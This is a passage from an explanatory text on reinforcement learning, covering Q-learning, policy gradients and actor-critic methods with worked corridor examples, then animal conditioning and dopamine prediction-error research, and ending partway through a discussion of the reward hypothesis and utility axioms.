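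By trying actions at random, the corridor agent can find both exits over repeated attempts. If it starts from cell 0 and is equally likely to move left or right at each step, it reaches the left exit first two times in three and the right exit first one time in three. But it also has to use what it has learned, or it will keep moving at random forever. The conflict between trying actions and using what has been learned is the *exploration–exploitation trade-off*.

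A common compromise is to take the action that looks best most of the time and a random action otherwise, as one of Sutton and Barto's learners did on the ten-action problems. This method takes the best-looking action equally often, however far ahead it looks. Murphy compares it with *Boltzmann exploration*, which makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(estimate/τ), where τ (tau) is a temperature that the designer sets. A higher temperature makes the choice more random.

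Suppose there are two actions, and ε-greedy exploration chooses at random one time in ten and otherwise takes the action with the higher estimated value. If the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1, it takes the higher-valued action 95% of the time, even though the estimates are close. Boltzmann exploration with τ = 1 takes that action 55% of the time. If the estimates are 1 and 9, ε-greedy still takes the lower-valued action 5% of the time, while Boltzmann exploration almost never does.

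Neither method identifies the actions that the agent knows little about. One remedy is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for actions that the agent has rarely tried in a given state. Another is to start all the estimates too high, so that the agent favours untried actions until experience lowers their estimates.

In a teaching example by Watkins, an agent explores a grid of 500 by 500 cells, with a target to reach and a "puddle" where the rewards are negative. Knowledge of the target spreads backwards slowly and unevenly, in long strips, because it follows the paths the agent happened to take. The agent also keeps using some paths that aren't the best. Watkins writes that starting the estimates too high would fix this in such a small world, but in a larger one the agent would spend far too long trying everything. He concludes that reinforcement learning "only provides half an algorithm",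 and that the control of exploration is the other half.

### The temporal-difference error

The second problem is what Minsky called credit assignment. When the corridor agent walks to the right exit, it receives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 2, and the first three moves deserve some of the credit for the 2.

The simplest solution, the *Monte Carlo* method, is to wait until the episode ends, calculate the return that followed each state, and average these returns over many episodes. The averages converge on the right values for the policy the agent is following, but the agent can't learn anything until the episode is over. The returns can also be very noisy, since each one depends on every chance event between that state and the end of the episode.

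Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait. After a single step, the agent compares its old estimate of the state with a slightly better-informed one, made up of the reward it has just received and its estimate for the state it has reached. The difference is the *temporal-difference error*, written δ (delta):

δ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

If δ is positive, things have turned out better than the agent predicted, so it raises V(Sₜ) a little. If δ is negative, it lowers V(Sₜ). When all the estimates are correct, δ is zero on average.

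Correcting one guess with another, which researchers call *bootstrapping*, works in the corridor because the exits provide real rewards. The estimates for the cells beside the exits become accurate first. The agent then uses them to correct the estimates for the neighbouring cells, and so on back from the exits.

### Q-learning

These errors are enough to judge a fixed policy. To find a better one, Watkins applied the same idea to actions. In Q-learning, the agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it makes this change:

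Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The arrow means "replace the old number with this one". The *step size* α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, calculated as if the agent will take the best action next.

Suppose the agent's estimate for moving right from cell 0 is 0.5. It moves right, receives a reward of 0, and its highest estimate in the new cell is 1. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1:

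1. The new evidence suggests a value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
2. The error is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.
3. The new estimate is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.54.

The agent received nothing on this step, but it learned something anyway, because it arrived somewhere better than it expected.

Credit moves back slowly this way. If an agent's estimates all start at 0 and α = 1, so that each estimate jumps straight to its new value, the first walk to the right exit changes only the last move's estimate, which becomes 2. The estimate for the move before it becomes 1.8 on the second walk, and the one before that becomes 1.62 on the third. The estimate for moving right from cell 0 reaches its true value of 1.458 only on the fourth walk. The agent needs just two trips to the left exit to learn that going left is worth 0.9.

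To speed this up, the agent can add up several real rewards before it relies on an estimate. With four real rewards, one walk to the right exit would be enough. However, longer sums vary more by chance, so the designer has to balance the speed of assigning credit against the noise.

The maximum in the update lets the agent explore without distorting what it learns. Even if the agent's next step is random, Q-learning uses the value of the best step. Singh et al. describe this as updating on the basis of hypothetical actions, and it is usually called *off-policy* learning. An alternative, Sarsa, uses the action that the agent will take. It therefore learns how good the agent's current policy is, random steps included, and finds the optimal policy only if the agent gradually stops taking random steps. Because Q-learning doesn't depend on who chose the actions, it can also learn from old records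 or from another agent's experience.

Taking the maximum also has a drawback, because the largest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, for the same reason that the winner of an auction has often overestimated the item's value. Murphy gives an example in which the agent can stop at once with a reward of 0, or go on to a state with many actions whose rewards average −0.1 but vary a lot. The agent should stop, but a few of the many actions will have done well by luck, so going on can look better. *Double Q-learning* reduces the problem by keeping two sets of estimates, one to choose the action and the other to estimate its value.

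### When does Q-learning work?

The 1992 proof by Watkins and Peter Dayan guarantees that Q-learning will find the correct values with probability 1, provided that certain conditions hold:

- The agent keeps a separate table entry for every action in every state.
- It tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The step size shrinks at a suitable rate. The steps must add up to infinity, so that the agent can recover from any starting guess, but their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the noise averages out. Steps of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on satisfy both requirements.
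- The rewards have limits on how large or small they can be.
- Either γ is below 1, or, as Tsitsiklis sums up the undiscounted case, every policy eventually leads to a final state where nothing more happens.

The guarantee applies only in the long run, and no real agent does anything infinitely often. The proof doesn't show that the estimates will be accurate after a million steps, or that the agent will behave well while it learns.

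The first condition fails in large tasks. A program that plays video games from the screen will almost never receive exactly the same picture twice, so a table is useless. Developers instead use a neural network that calculates an estimate for each action from the state. The network can generalise from pictures it was trained on to similar ones. But an update for one state also changes the estimates for many others, and the proof no longer applies.

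Two states are enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose every reward is 0, so the true values are 0 as well. State A leads to state B, and B leads to the end. The "network" is a single number w, and it gives A the value w and B the value 2w. Start with w = 1, γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1:

1. An update at A aims for 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, while the current value is 1.
2. The error is 0.98, so w rises to 1.098.
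3. The value of B has now risen as well, to 2.196, so the next update at A aims higher still.

If the agent updates only at A, w grows by almost 10% with each update, without limit. An update at B would pull w back down, and an agent learning from its own journeys would make that update every time it passed through B. But an off-policy agent may be learning from records with many moves out of A and hardly any out of B.

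Researchers use the term *deadly triad* for the combination of a network or other approximation in place of a table, estimates updated from other estimates, and off-policy data. The standard demonstration, which Murphy describes, has seven states, and every reward is 0. The approximation could represent the true values perfectly with all eight of its weights set to 0, but the weights instead grow without limit during training.

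Despite this risk, large networks often learn well in practice. In 2015, the deep Q-network, or DQN, played a range of Atari games better than people. It used a frozen copy of its network to calculate the targets, so that they didn't change after every update. It also stored its experiences and learned from random samples of them, because consecutive moments in a game are too similar.

Murphy reports a 2024 proof that temporal-difference learning with a neural network can converge even on off-policy data. The proof requires a limit on the weights of the last layer, a wide enough layer before it, and a normalising step that stops signals inside the network from growing too large. An ordinary large network has no such guarantee, and converging to accurate values also requires a network that can represent the true values.

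An agent can be very good without being optimal. The backgammon program TD-Gammon played with exceptional skill, yet Sutton and Barto think it may have made bad decisions in a large fraction of all possible positions. These would be positions that rarely come up in games between strong players. An agent that learns from experience puts most of its effort into the situations it meets, which is efficient but can leave it poorly prepared for different ones.

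### Adjusting the policy directly

The methods so far learn values and compare them to pick actions. *Policy-gradient* methods skip the comparison and adjust the policy itself. This is useful when there are too many actions to compare, as with a robot arm that can apply any voltage within a range.

The policy is usually a neural network. Let θ (theta) stand for all its adjustable numbers, and let πθ(a) be the probability that it picks action a. The aim is to find out how to change θ so that the expected return goes up. It is easiest to start with a task that consists of a single decision:

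1. The expected reward is each action's reward times its probability, added up: J(θ) = Σₐ πθ(a) R(a).
2. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction of change in θ that makes a quantity rise fastest. The rewards themselves don't depend on θ, so ∇J = Σₐ R(a) ∇πθ(a).
3. The agent can't calculate this sum, because it would need to know the reward for every action, including those it has never tried.
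4. A rule from calculus helps: ∇πθ(a) = πθ(a) ∇log πθ(a). Putting this in gives ∇J = Σₐ πθ(a) R(a) ∇log πθ(a).
5. This is now an average over actions, in which each one counts as often as the policy picks it. The agent can estimate such an average just by acting.

So the agent tries an action a, receives a reward r, and makes the change

θ ← θ + α r ∇log πθ(a)

The last part, ∇log πθ(a), is the direction of change in the parameters θ that makes the action the agent tried more likely. The reward only multiplies that change, so a large positive reward makes the action much more likely, a small positive one makes it slightly more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

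For tasks with many steps, the derivation is nearly the same. The probability of a whole episode is a long product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they don't depend on θ. The agent therefore never needs to know P. An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so each action gets the return that followed it as its weight:

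θ ← θ + α γᵗ Gₜ ∇log πθ(Aₜ|Sₜ)

This is the REINFORCE algorithm, from 1992. The extra γᵗ is there because later decisions count for less when measured from the start.

The corridor can be turned into a single decision by letting the agent choose an exit at the start and then walk straight to it. With γ = 0.9, the left exit is worth 0.9 and the right exit 1.458. Let θ be a single number, and let the probability of choosing right be 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 the two exits are equally likely, and ∇log πθ is +0.5 for right and −0.5 for left. With a step size of 0.1, this is what happens:

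| Exit the agent tries | Weight | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | −0.045 |
| Right | 1.458 | +0.073 |

Trying the left exit makes the agent more likely to go left again, even though left is the worse choice. The agent improves only because trying the right exit increases its tendency to go right by more. Over many tries, the average change is about +0.014 per try in favour of right, but an unlucky early run of lefts could make the agent much more likely to go left.

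To deal with this, the agent can subtract a *baseline* from the weight, such as the average return so far. Here the average is 1.179, so the weight is −0.279 for left and +0.279 for right. Both actions now change θ by about +0.014, because trying left makes left less likely and trying right makes right more likely. This removes the noise in this example. The average change stays the same for any baseline that doesn't depend on the action, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and pushing them all equally has no effect. Michie's revised tic-tac-toe program used a similar baseline.

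The rule is close to Thorndike's law of effect. It describes how reward changes a policy during training, but not whether the trained agent pursues reward.

### Actors and critics

A baseline is more useful if it depends on the state. A return of 1 is poor from the cell next to the right exit but excellent from a state where the agent usually does much worse. Many methods therefore train a value function alongside the policy to provide this baseline. These are called *actor-critic* methods, with the policy as the *actor* and the value function as the *critic*. The 1983 program that learned to balance a pole was an early example.

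In the simplest modern version, the temporal-difference error updates both the critic and the actor. Suppose the critic values cell 0 at 0.5 and the next cell at 1. The agent moves right and receives a reward of 0, so with γ = 0.9 the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4. The critic raises its value for cell 0, and the actor makes moving right from there more likely, weighting its update by 0.4. Both can learn after every step, without waiting for the episode to end.

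The critic's estimates are less noisy than full returns, but an inaccurate critic can push the actor in the wrong direction. *Generalized advantage estimation* mixes these estimates with full returns. It adds up the temporal-difference errors over the steps that follow, giving later ones less weight, and the designer decides how quickly the weights fall. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which developers have used to train language models, is another method that combines a policy with estimates of how much better each action was than expected.

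Murphy writes that, for many common kinds of policy, policy-gradient methods provably converge to a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change would improve. Q-learning with a neural network has no such guarantee. But there may be a much better policy elsewhere, and the agent may take a very long time to reach even the local optimum. In the two-exit example, the average change in θ is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing right. If p has fallen to 1%, learning is about 25 times slower than it was at 50%, because the agent hardly ever tries the exit it needs to learn about.

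## Do animals learn the way reinforcement learning says?

Reinforcement learning took ideas from the study of animals, and psychologists and neuroscientists have since used its algorithms to explain animal learning and behaviour. The algorithms explain well how animals learn to predict food or pain, but explain less well what animals then do. Sutton and Barto claim only a partial match between the algorithms and animal learning, and describe reinforcement learning as an abstract framework for AI and engineering that is not meant to model animal behaviour in detail.

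### Learning from surprise

Many psychologists used to think that an animal would connect a signal with food or pain if one followed the other closely and often enough. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin showed that this wasn't sufficient. His rats pressed a lever for food, and occasionally a signal came on and ended with an electric shock. Rats press less when frightened, so Kamin measured their fear of a signal by how much they slowed down. On his scale, 0.5 meant that a rat pressed as usual during the signal and 0 meant that it stopped completely.

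Kamin gave one group of rats 16 shocks after a noise, then eight after a noise and a light together. A second group had only the eight shocks after the noise and light. When he then turned on the light alone, the second group almost stopped pressing (a score of 0.05), while the first group hardly reacted (0.45). Both groups had seen the light come before a shock eight times, but what the first group had already learned about the noise seemed to have *blocked* learning about the light.

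Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking in 1972 with a rule in which animals learn only when something surprises them. Each signal has a strength V, and after each trial the strength of every signal that was present changes by

ΔV = αβ(R − V_total)

Here R is the greatest strength that the food or shock can support, and V_total is the sum of the strengths of all the signals present. The learning rate has two parts, α for the signal and β for the outcome. Suppose that a tone and a light come before food, with R = 1 and αβ = 0.2 for both:

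| Trials with tone and light together | Error | Tone afterwards | Light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| New animal, trial 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| New animal, trial 2 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| New animal, trial 3 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| New animal, after many trials | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Animal that fully expects food after the tone, any trial | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the tone already fully predicts the food, the error is zero and the light gains no strength. After only ten trials with the tone alone, the tone would have a strength of 0.89, and the light could still gain about 0.05.

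More strangely, the rule also predicts that a signal can lose strength even when food always follows it. Suppose an animal learns about the tone and the light separately, until each has a strength of 1, and then gets both together with the usual portion of food. The error is 1 − 2 = −1, so both signals should lose strength. Psychologists have found this effect too, and call it *overexpectation*.

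As Sutton and Barto point out, the Rescorla–Wagner rule is essentially the Widrow–Hoff method, which is supervised learning. Kamin's rats also had no control over the shocks. So blocking is good evidence that animals learn from prediction errors, but not that they choose actions by trial and error.

### What the rule leaves out

The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats a whole trial as a single moment, so it can't explain why the order and timing of signals matter. It also wrongly predicts the result of one of Pavlov's experiments. His assistant taught a dog to expect food after the sound of a metronome, then showed it a black square followed by the metronome, with no food. Within ten trials the dog was salivating at the square. Under the rule, the missing food gives a negative error, so the square should have become a sign that no food was coming.

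Temporal-difference learning accounts for this because a rise in predicted reward has the same effect on learning as a reward. If the metronome has a value of 1 and γ = 0.9, the error when it follows the square is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the square gains value. The metronome loses value because no food follows it, so the square's value should rise and later fall. Sutton and Barto report this pattern in their simulations and in animals.

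A better test of the model is whether it can predict something nobody has seen yet. The temporal-difference model predicts that blocking will fail if the new signal starts *before* the familiar one, and that the familiar signal will then lose strength. In 1987, Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham tested this in rabbits learning to close their third eyelid before a puff of air, and the results confirmed the prediction. Models without temporal differences have considerable difficulty explaining these results.

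The model still depends on an assumption about how an animal's brain represents the time since a signal began. Sutton and Barto show that different assumptions give different predictions about when the animal will respond.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued, in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, that some brain cells appear to signal the temporal-difference error. Schultz's laboratory had recorded the activity of midbrain cells in monkeys. These cells release dopamine, a chemical messenger. They fired a burst when a monkey received an unexpected drop of juice. Once the monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, they fired the burst at the cue instead of at the juice. If the juice didn't come, the cells fired less than usual at the time it was due.

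With a reward of 1 and no discounting, the temporal-difference errors are:

| Event | Reward + next value − old value | Error | Dopamine cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | 1 + 0 − 0 | 1 | burst |
| Unexpected cue that predicts juice | 0 + 1 − 0 | 1 | burst |
| Expected juice | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 | little change |
| Expected juice does not come | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 | dip |

The match was remarkable because Sutton and Barto had not designed the algorithm to explain dopamine. But recordings alone can't show that the bursts cause learning, so researchers use light to switch dopamine cells on or off at chosen moments. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) studied animals that received a reward first and a cue afterwards. When the researchers suppressed dopamine cells between the reward and the cue, the animals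 no longer formed the usual associations. Seitz and colleagues concluded that dopamine errors help animals learn about events in general, rather than just attaching value to a cue.

A further refinement deals with uncertain rewards by letting cells learn at different rates from positive and negative errors. Suppose a cue brings either one or nine drops of juice, with equal probability. In the standard account, every cell's prediction settles at the average of five. But a cell that learns three times as fast from positive errors as from negative ones will settle at seven, where the upward and downward adjustments balance (3 × (9 − 7) = 7 − 1). A cell with the opposite bias will settle at three. If four drops then arrive, the first cell will have a negative error and the second a positive one.

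In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reported that dopamine cells in mice differ in this way. Together, the cells could therefore represent the whole range of likely rewards, which is called *distributional coding*. This account changes what the brain is thought to predict but still relies on prediction errors. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, a modelling paper from 2025, describes one way the brain might do this. In its model, one pathway in the striatum, a region that receives dopamine, learns mainly from positive errors and another learns mainly from negative errors.

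### Rats that learn without food

Rats can learn from experience that contains no reward, which the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms cannot do. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points, once a day for 17 days. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and a third found none until day 11. Up to then the third group had made about as many wrong turns as the group that never found food, but on day 12, after a single meal in the maze, it did about as well as the group that had found food every day.

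A Q-learning agent whose estimates start at 0 could not do this. Its estimates would stay at 0 for the first ten days, and the first meal would change only the estimate for the last turn. Psychologists call what the rats did *latent learning*. It counts against *model-free* learning, which stores only values or a policy. *Model-based* reinforcement learning explains it easily, because an agent can learn a map of the maze before there is any food, as Tolman thought his rats did.

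Adams and Dickinson found more evidence for a model in 1981. They taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then took the lever away and gave the rats free pellets followed by injections that made them sick. When the lever came back, it no longer delivered pellets. From the start, these rats pressed it much less than rats that had not been sick, although pressing had never been followed by sickness. They seem to have combined the knowledge that pressing brings pellets with the knowledge that pellets bring nausea. This explanation is widely accepted, though some psychologists dispute it.

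In a 1982 experiment by Adams, rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever pressed it much less after the pellets had made them sick, while rats that had earned 500 carried on pressing. The extra training had apparently turned a choice into a habit. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan suggested in 2005 that animals can both plan and act on stored values, and use whichever is more reliable at the time. Planning works well early on because an animal needs little experience to learn what each action leads to, while stored values become more reliable with practice.

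### Learning that comes with biases

Animals learn some connections far more easily than others. John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed this in 1966 with rats that drank saccharin-flavoured water while each lick set off a light and a noise. Some rats then became ill from radiation or a toxin, and others received electric shocks. Later, the rats that had been ill avoided only the taste, while the shocked rats avoided only the light and noise.

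The original Rescorla–Wagner rule can't produce this result. If the taste and the light start with no strength and always appear together, the ratio of their strengths depends only on their α values. Changing the outcome changes β for both, so the taste can't become stronger than the light when the outcome is illness but weaker when it is shock. A separate learning rate for each pair of signal and outcome would fix this. Rats can also learn to avoid a taste when the illness comes hours later, far beyond the 30 to 40 seconds that Hull allowed for his traces. A designer could give an agent a slower-fading trace for tastes, but the theory of reinforcement learning doesn't predict that tastes need one.

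Instinct can also interfere with behaviour trained by reward. Keller and Marian Breland had worked with Skinner before they went into business training animals for shows and advertisements. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961) they described a raccoon that had to drop coins into a box for food. It learned to do this with one coin, though it was reluctant to let go. With two, it spent seconds or minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box, although this delayed its food. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, but after weeks or months they began to drop the coins on the way, push them around with their snouts and toss them in the air.

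This is harder to explain than slow learning, because the animals had already learned the task and then got worse at it. They treated the coins much as raccoons and pigs treat food. Plausibly, the coins came to predict food and so triggered instinctive ways of handling food. Dayan and colleagues modelled this kind of conflict in 2006 by combining learned choices with built-in responses to predicted rewards. Their model still uses values and prediction errors, but the agent doesn't always pick the action that brings the most reward.

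Built-in responses can also help an animal learn faster, because it chooses among a few likely actions instead of trying everything. Sutton and Barto compare the clawing and biting of Thorndike's cats to the limited set of actions that a designer allows an agent in each state.

### Skinner's pigeons

In 1948 Skinner reported an experiment in which hungry pigeons received food at regular intervals, whatever they did. Six of his eight birds developed clear habits. One turned anticlockwise two or three times between meals, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. Skinner compared this to superstition. He thought each bird did more of whatever it happened to be doing when the food came, which made it more likely to be doing the same thing the next time.

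A reinforcement learning agent can behave this way too. Under REINFORCE, a short run of coincidences can make it prefer one action, even if its actions don't affect the reward.

John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment and published a very different interpretation in 1971. They recorded the birds' behaviour throughout the gaps between meals and found that the birds were more alike than Skinner's account suggests. Early in each gap, the birds tended to do things like turning and pacing. As the next meal approached, most pecked at the wall near the feeder. Pecking also replaced behaviour that had come right before the food in earlier sessions, so accidental reinforcement could not be the explanation. The birds seem to have learned when food was due and responded to that prediction with behaviour typical of their species.

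Temporal-difference learning can explain how animals predict when food will come, but not why a pigeon that expects food pecks at a wall. To explain the pecking, researchers need knowledge specific to pigeons.

### Do animals learn backwards from rewards?

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) posed a serious challenge to the dopamine theory in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. In temporal-difference learning, a cue makes an animal predict what will follow. They proposed that an animal instead waits for a reward and then searches its memory for what came before. Their model is called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), short for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations".

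The animal keeps track of how often the cue came before a reward, and can work out the chance of a reward after the cue with Bayes' rule:

P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose there are 100 cues and 10 rewards, and a cue comes before every reward. The probability that a cue preceded a given reward is 100%, but the probability that a reward follows a given cue is only 1 × 10/100 = 10%. On this theory, dopamine signals that an event matters enough for the brain to learn its causes.

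ANCCR also reproduces many of the classic results, including blocking, so Jeong and colleagues looked for situations where the two theories make different predictions. In one, mice that had never had sugar water in the laboratory received drops of it at random times, about 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine signals prediction error, the response should start high and fall slightly as the mice come to expect sugar there. Instead it grew in every mouse. The mice licked up the sugar eagerly from the first drop, so they weren't just slowly discovering that they liked it.

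In another test, the researchers lengthened the delay between a cue and its reward from three seconds to nine. The mice soon learned to lick later. If later rewards are discounted, the cue should have become less valuable and produced less dopamine, but the dopamine response hardly changed.

*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) replied in defence of prediction error with an experiment that gave mice extra rewards on top of those that followed a familiar odour. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less after the familiar odour and their dopamine response to it fell. When another odour announced the extra rewards, neither changed. ANCCR predicts a decline in both cases, because it relies on how often the odour preceded a reward, and that share fell in both.

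Temporal-difference learning can explain the difference if the time between trials counts as a state with its own value. Unannounced rewards make waiting more valuable, so the odour is less of an improvement. In an invented example with no discounting, if the odour has a value of 0.9 and the value of waiting rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the prediction error at the odour falls from 0.8 to 0.5. When another odour announces the extra rewards, the learner credits them to that odour, and the value of waiting stays low. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in the same journal, concluded that the findings reaffirm the prediction-error theory.

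The disagreement is partly about which states the animal distinguishes. A temporal-difference model that ignores the time between trials would fail Qian's test. Adding that time as a state is reasonable, but a theory is difficult to refute if researchers can choose its states after seeing the results. Not every experiment of this type favours prediction error. Garr, Cheng and Jeong (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, gave animals two cues for two different foods and also delivered one of the foods without a cue. A standard reinforcement learning model did not explain the dopamine responses well, and a causal model did better.

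### The 2026 evidence

Newer experiments measure how fast animals learn. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained mice to expect sugar after a tone. Mice with about 60 seconds between trials needed 94 trials on average before they started licking before the sugar arrived, while mice with 600 seconds between trials needed about nine. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after a tenth as many trials in the second group. Both groups therefore needed roughly the same total time, and nine out of ten trials in the faster schedule seem to have added nothing to learning.

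Burke and colleagues checked several other explanations. Mice given only six trials a day, 60 seconds apart, did not learn faster, so the benefit of longer gaps didn't come from having fewer rewards each day. The rule failed when the gap was an hour, where it predicted learning in 1.3 trials but the mice took 3.6.

ANCCR predicts such a rule over the shorter gaps, because it adjusts how much the animal learns from each reward according to how rare rewards are. Burke's team could not reproduce the rule with any of the settings they tried for a common temporal-difference model. A version with the learning rate tied to the gap by hand came closer, but still needed more total time when the gaps were longer. The result is evidence against the idea that animals learn a fixed amount from each pairing of cue and reward. In *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between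 events*, Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) had already argued against that idea on other grounds. In their account, learning depends on how much information a cue gives about *when* the reward will come.

In a January 2026 preprint, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues tested how animals forget. They taught mice that sugar could follow either of two tones, A and B. In one group, they then played A without sugar for five days, until the mice stopped responding. On later days they played only B, which was still followed by sugar half the time. When sugar began to follow A again, these mice were slow to relearn the link. Mice that had not had the rewarded B sessions after A stopped being rewarded relearned it within a few trials.

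So rewards that came days later, without A, seem to have weakened the memory of A. This is what we would expect if the animal checks after each reward whether A came before it. In the main rival models, memories survive because the animal infers that it has entered a new situation, so five days of A without sugar should have protected the memory from anything that happened with B.

Other researchers keep the prediction error but think dopamine also has a second role. In another preprint, *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) found that mice licked more on trials when the cue produced more dopamine, even after they had finished learning. Bursts of dopamine between trials, when there was no cue, often came just before extra licking. In the usual temporal-difference account, the error only changes future behaviour,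 but here it seems to affect behaviour straight away. However, the bursts between trials had no clear effect in mice whose extra rewards all came with a cue.

The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* reports that, in mouse experiments by Naoshige Uchida's group at Harvard, a circuit of two types of neuron was central to calculating the prediction error. Uchida also co-wrote the papers by Qian and Hennig, while the studies by Burke and by Jeong come from the laboratory that invented ANCCR. The most informative next step would be for each side to run the other's experiments. For now, dopamine often behaves like a temporal-difference error, but that does not show that the brain uses the temporal-difference algorithm.

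### Reinforcers, rewards and evolution

Comparing animals with reinforcement learning agents is also difficult because psychologists and computer scientists identify rewards differently. Psychologists identify a reinforcer by its effect on behaviour, so if food pellets make a rat sick and it stops caring about them, the pellets are no longer reinforcers for that rat.

A reward function doesn't depend on what the agent does. If the designer of the soda-can robot decides that a can is worth 1, it is still worth 1 when the robot ignores every can it sees, and the robot is then performing badly. A rat that ignores a pellet hasn't failed at anything, because no one has set a standard for it.

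It is hard to test whether an animal maximizes its rewards, because you can make any behaviour look optimal by assuming enough rewards. You could explain the Brelands' raccoon by assuming that it found rubbing coins together rewarding, but you would need separate evidence for this, such as a raccoon that learns a new trick just for the chance to rub coins.

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto (2009) proposed a way to think about an animal's reward function in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They separate it from *fitness*, which measures how well a whole life went in evolutionary terms. An animal can't learn from its fitness as it goes along, but evolution can favour animals whose rewards lead them to do well. The best reward function is then

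r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)]

Here h is the life history of an agent that learns with reward function r, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The average is over the environments the agent might be born into, and "argmax" means the r with the highest average. So the best reward function depends on where the agent lives, how long it lives and how well it learns.

They tested the idea on simulated agents whose fitness depended only on how much they ate. In one world, food came in boxes that stayed empty for the first half of each agent's life. A computer search over many reward functions found that the agents did best when they were rewarded for opening boxes as well as for eating. These agents practised opening the empty boxes, which an observer might have called play, and were ready when the food appeared.

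Rewards shaped by evolution can also lead an animal to seek things that don't benefit it. Garcia and Koelling's rats drank water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Rats will work for saccharin anyway, presumably because the sweet things their ancestors ate usually contained sugar.

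## Can every goal be expressed as a reward?

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* proposes that any goal can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward. If he is right, there is always a suitable reward function for a designer to look for. The hypothesis is easy to accept for a robot that collects cans, but less obvious for goals such as "never run a serious risk" or "go home the same way you came".

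*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a different claim, although Sutton co-wrote it. It suggests that intelligence, including abilities like perception, memory and language, develops because it helps an agent get reward. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it put them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. Even a reward of 1 for every round pebble might eventually lead an agent to learn about tides, persuade people to help it and set up a pebble-collecting company.

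Either hypothesis could be true without the other. An agent might become intelligent by learning to collect pebbles even if some goals can't be expressed as a reward. Every goal might also be expressible as a reward without any agent ever becoming intelligent by pursuing one.

### Goals as preferences

Whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out which conditions a goal has to meet for the hypothesis to hold. They define a goal as a preference between *histories*, which are records of everything an agent has observed and done. Since chance affects what happens, the preferences also have to cover lotteries, such as a 70% chance of one history and a 30% chance of another. One policy is better than another if, from some step onwards, it always gives the preferred lottery.

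The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used them in the 1940s as a definition of rational choice. Suppose that you like apples best, then bananas, then chocolate:

- *Completeness*: you can compare any two options. If someone offers you an apple or a pear, you may prefer one or like both equally, but you can't have no view at all.
- *Transitivity*: since you prefer an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, you also prefer an apple to chocolate.
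- *Independence*: mixing the same third option into both sides doesn't change your preference. One coin gives you an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and another gives you a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. If both coins have the same chance of heads, you should choose the first.
- *Continuity*: there is a break-even point. For some chance of heads, you would be equally happy with a banana for certain or with a coin that gives you an apple on heads and chocolate on tails.

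If your preferences satisfy all four axioms, you can give every option a number, its *utility*, so that you always prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility. Conversely, if such numbers exist, your preferences satisfy the axioms. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) shows how to find the numbers. If the apple has a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0, and your break-even point for the banana is a 70% chance of the apple, then the banana has a utility of 0.7.

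The numbers 0 and 1 are arbitrary. If chocolate got 10 and the apple got 30, the banana would get 24, and you would make the same choices. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) therefore treats rewards as a notation for goals. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two sets of numbers have the same meaning if they put the options in the same order.

### The fifth axiom

Once every history has a utility, it is easy to turn the goal into rewards. At each step, the designer pays the agent the change in utility:

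reward for a step = u(history including the step) − u(history before the step)

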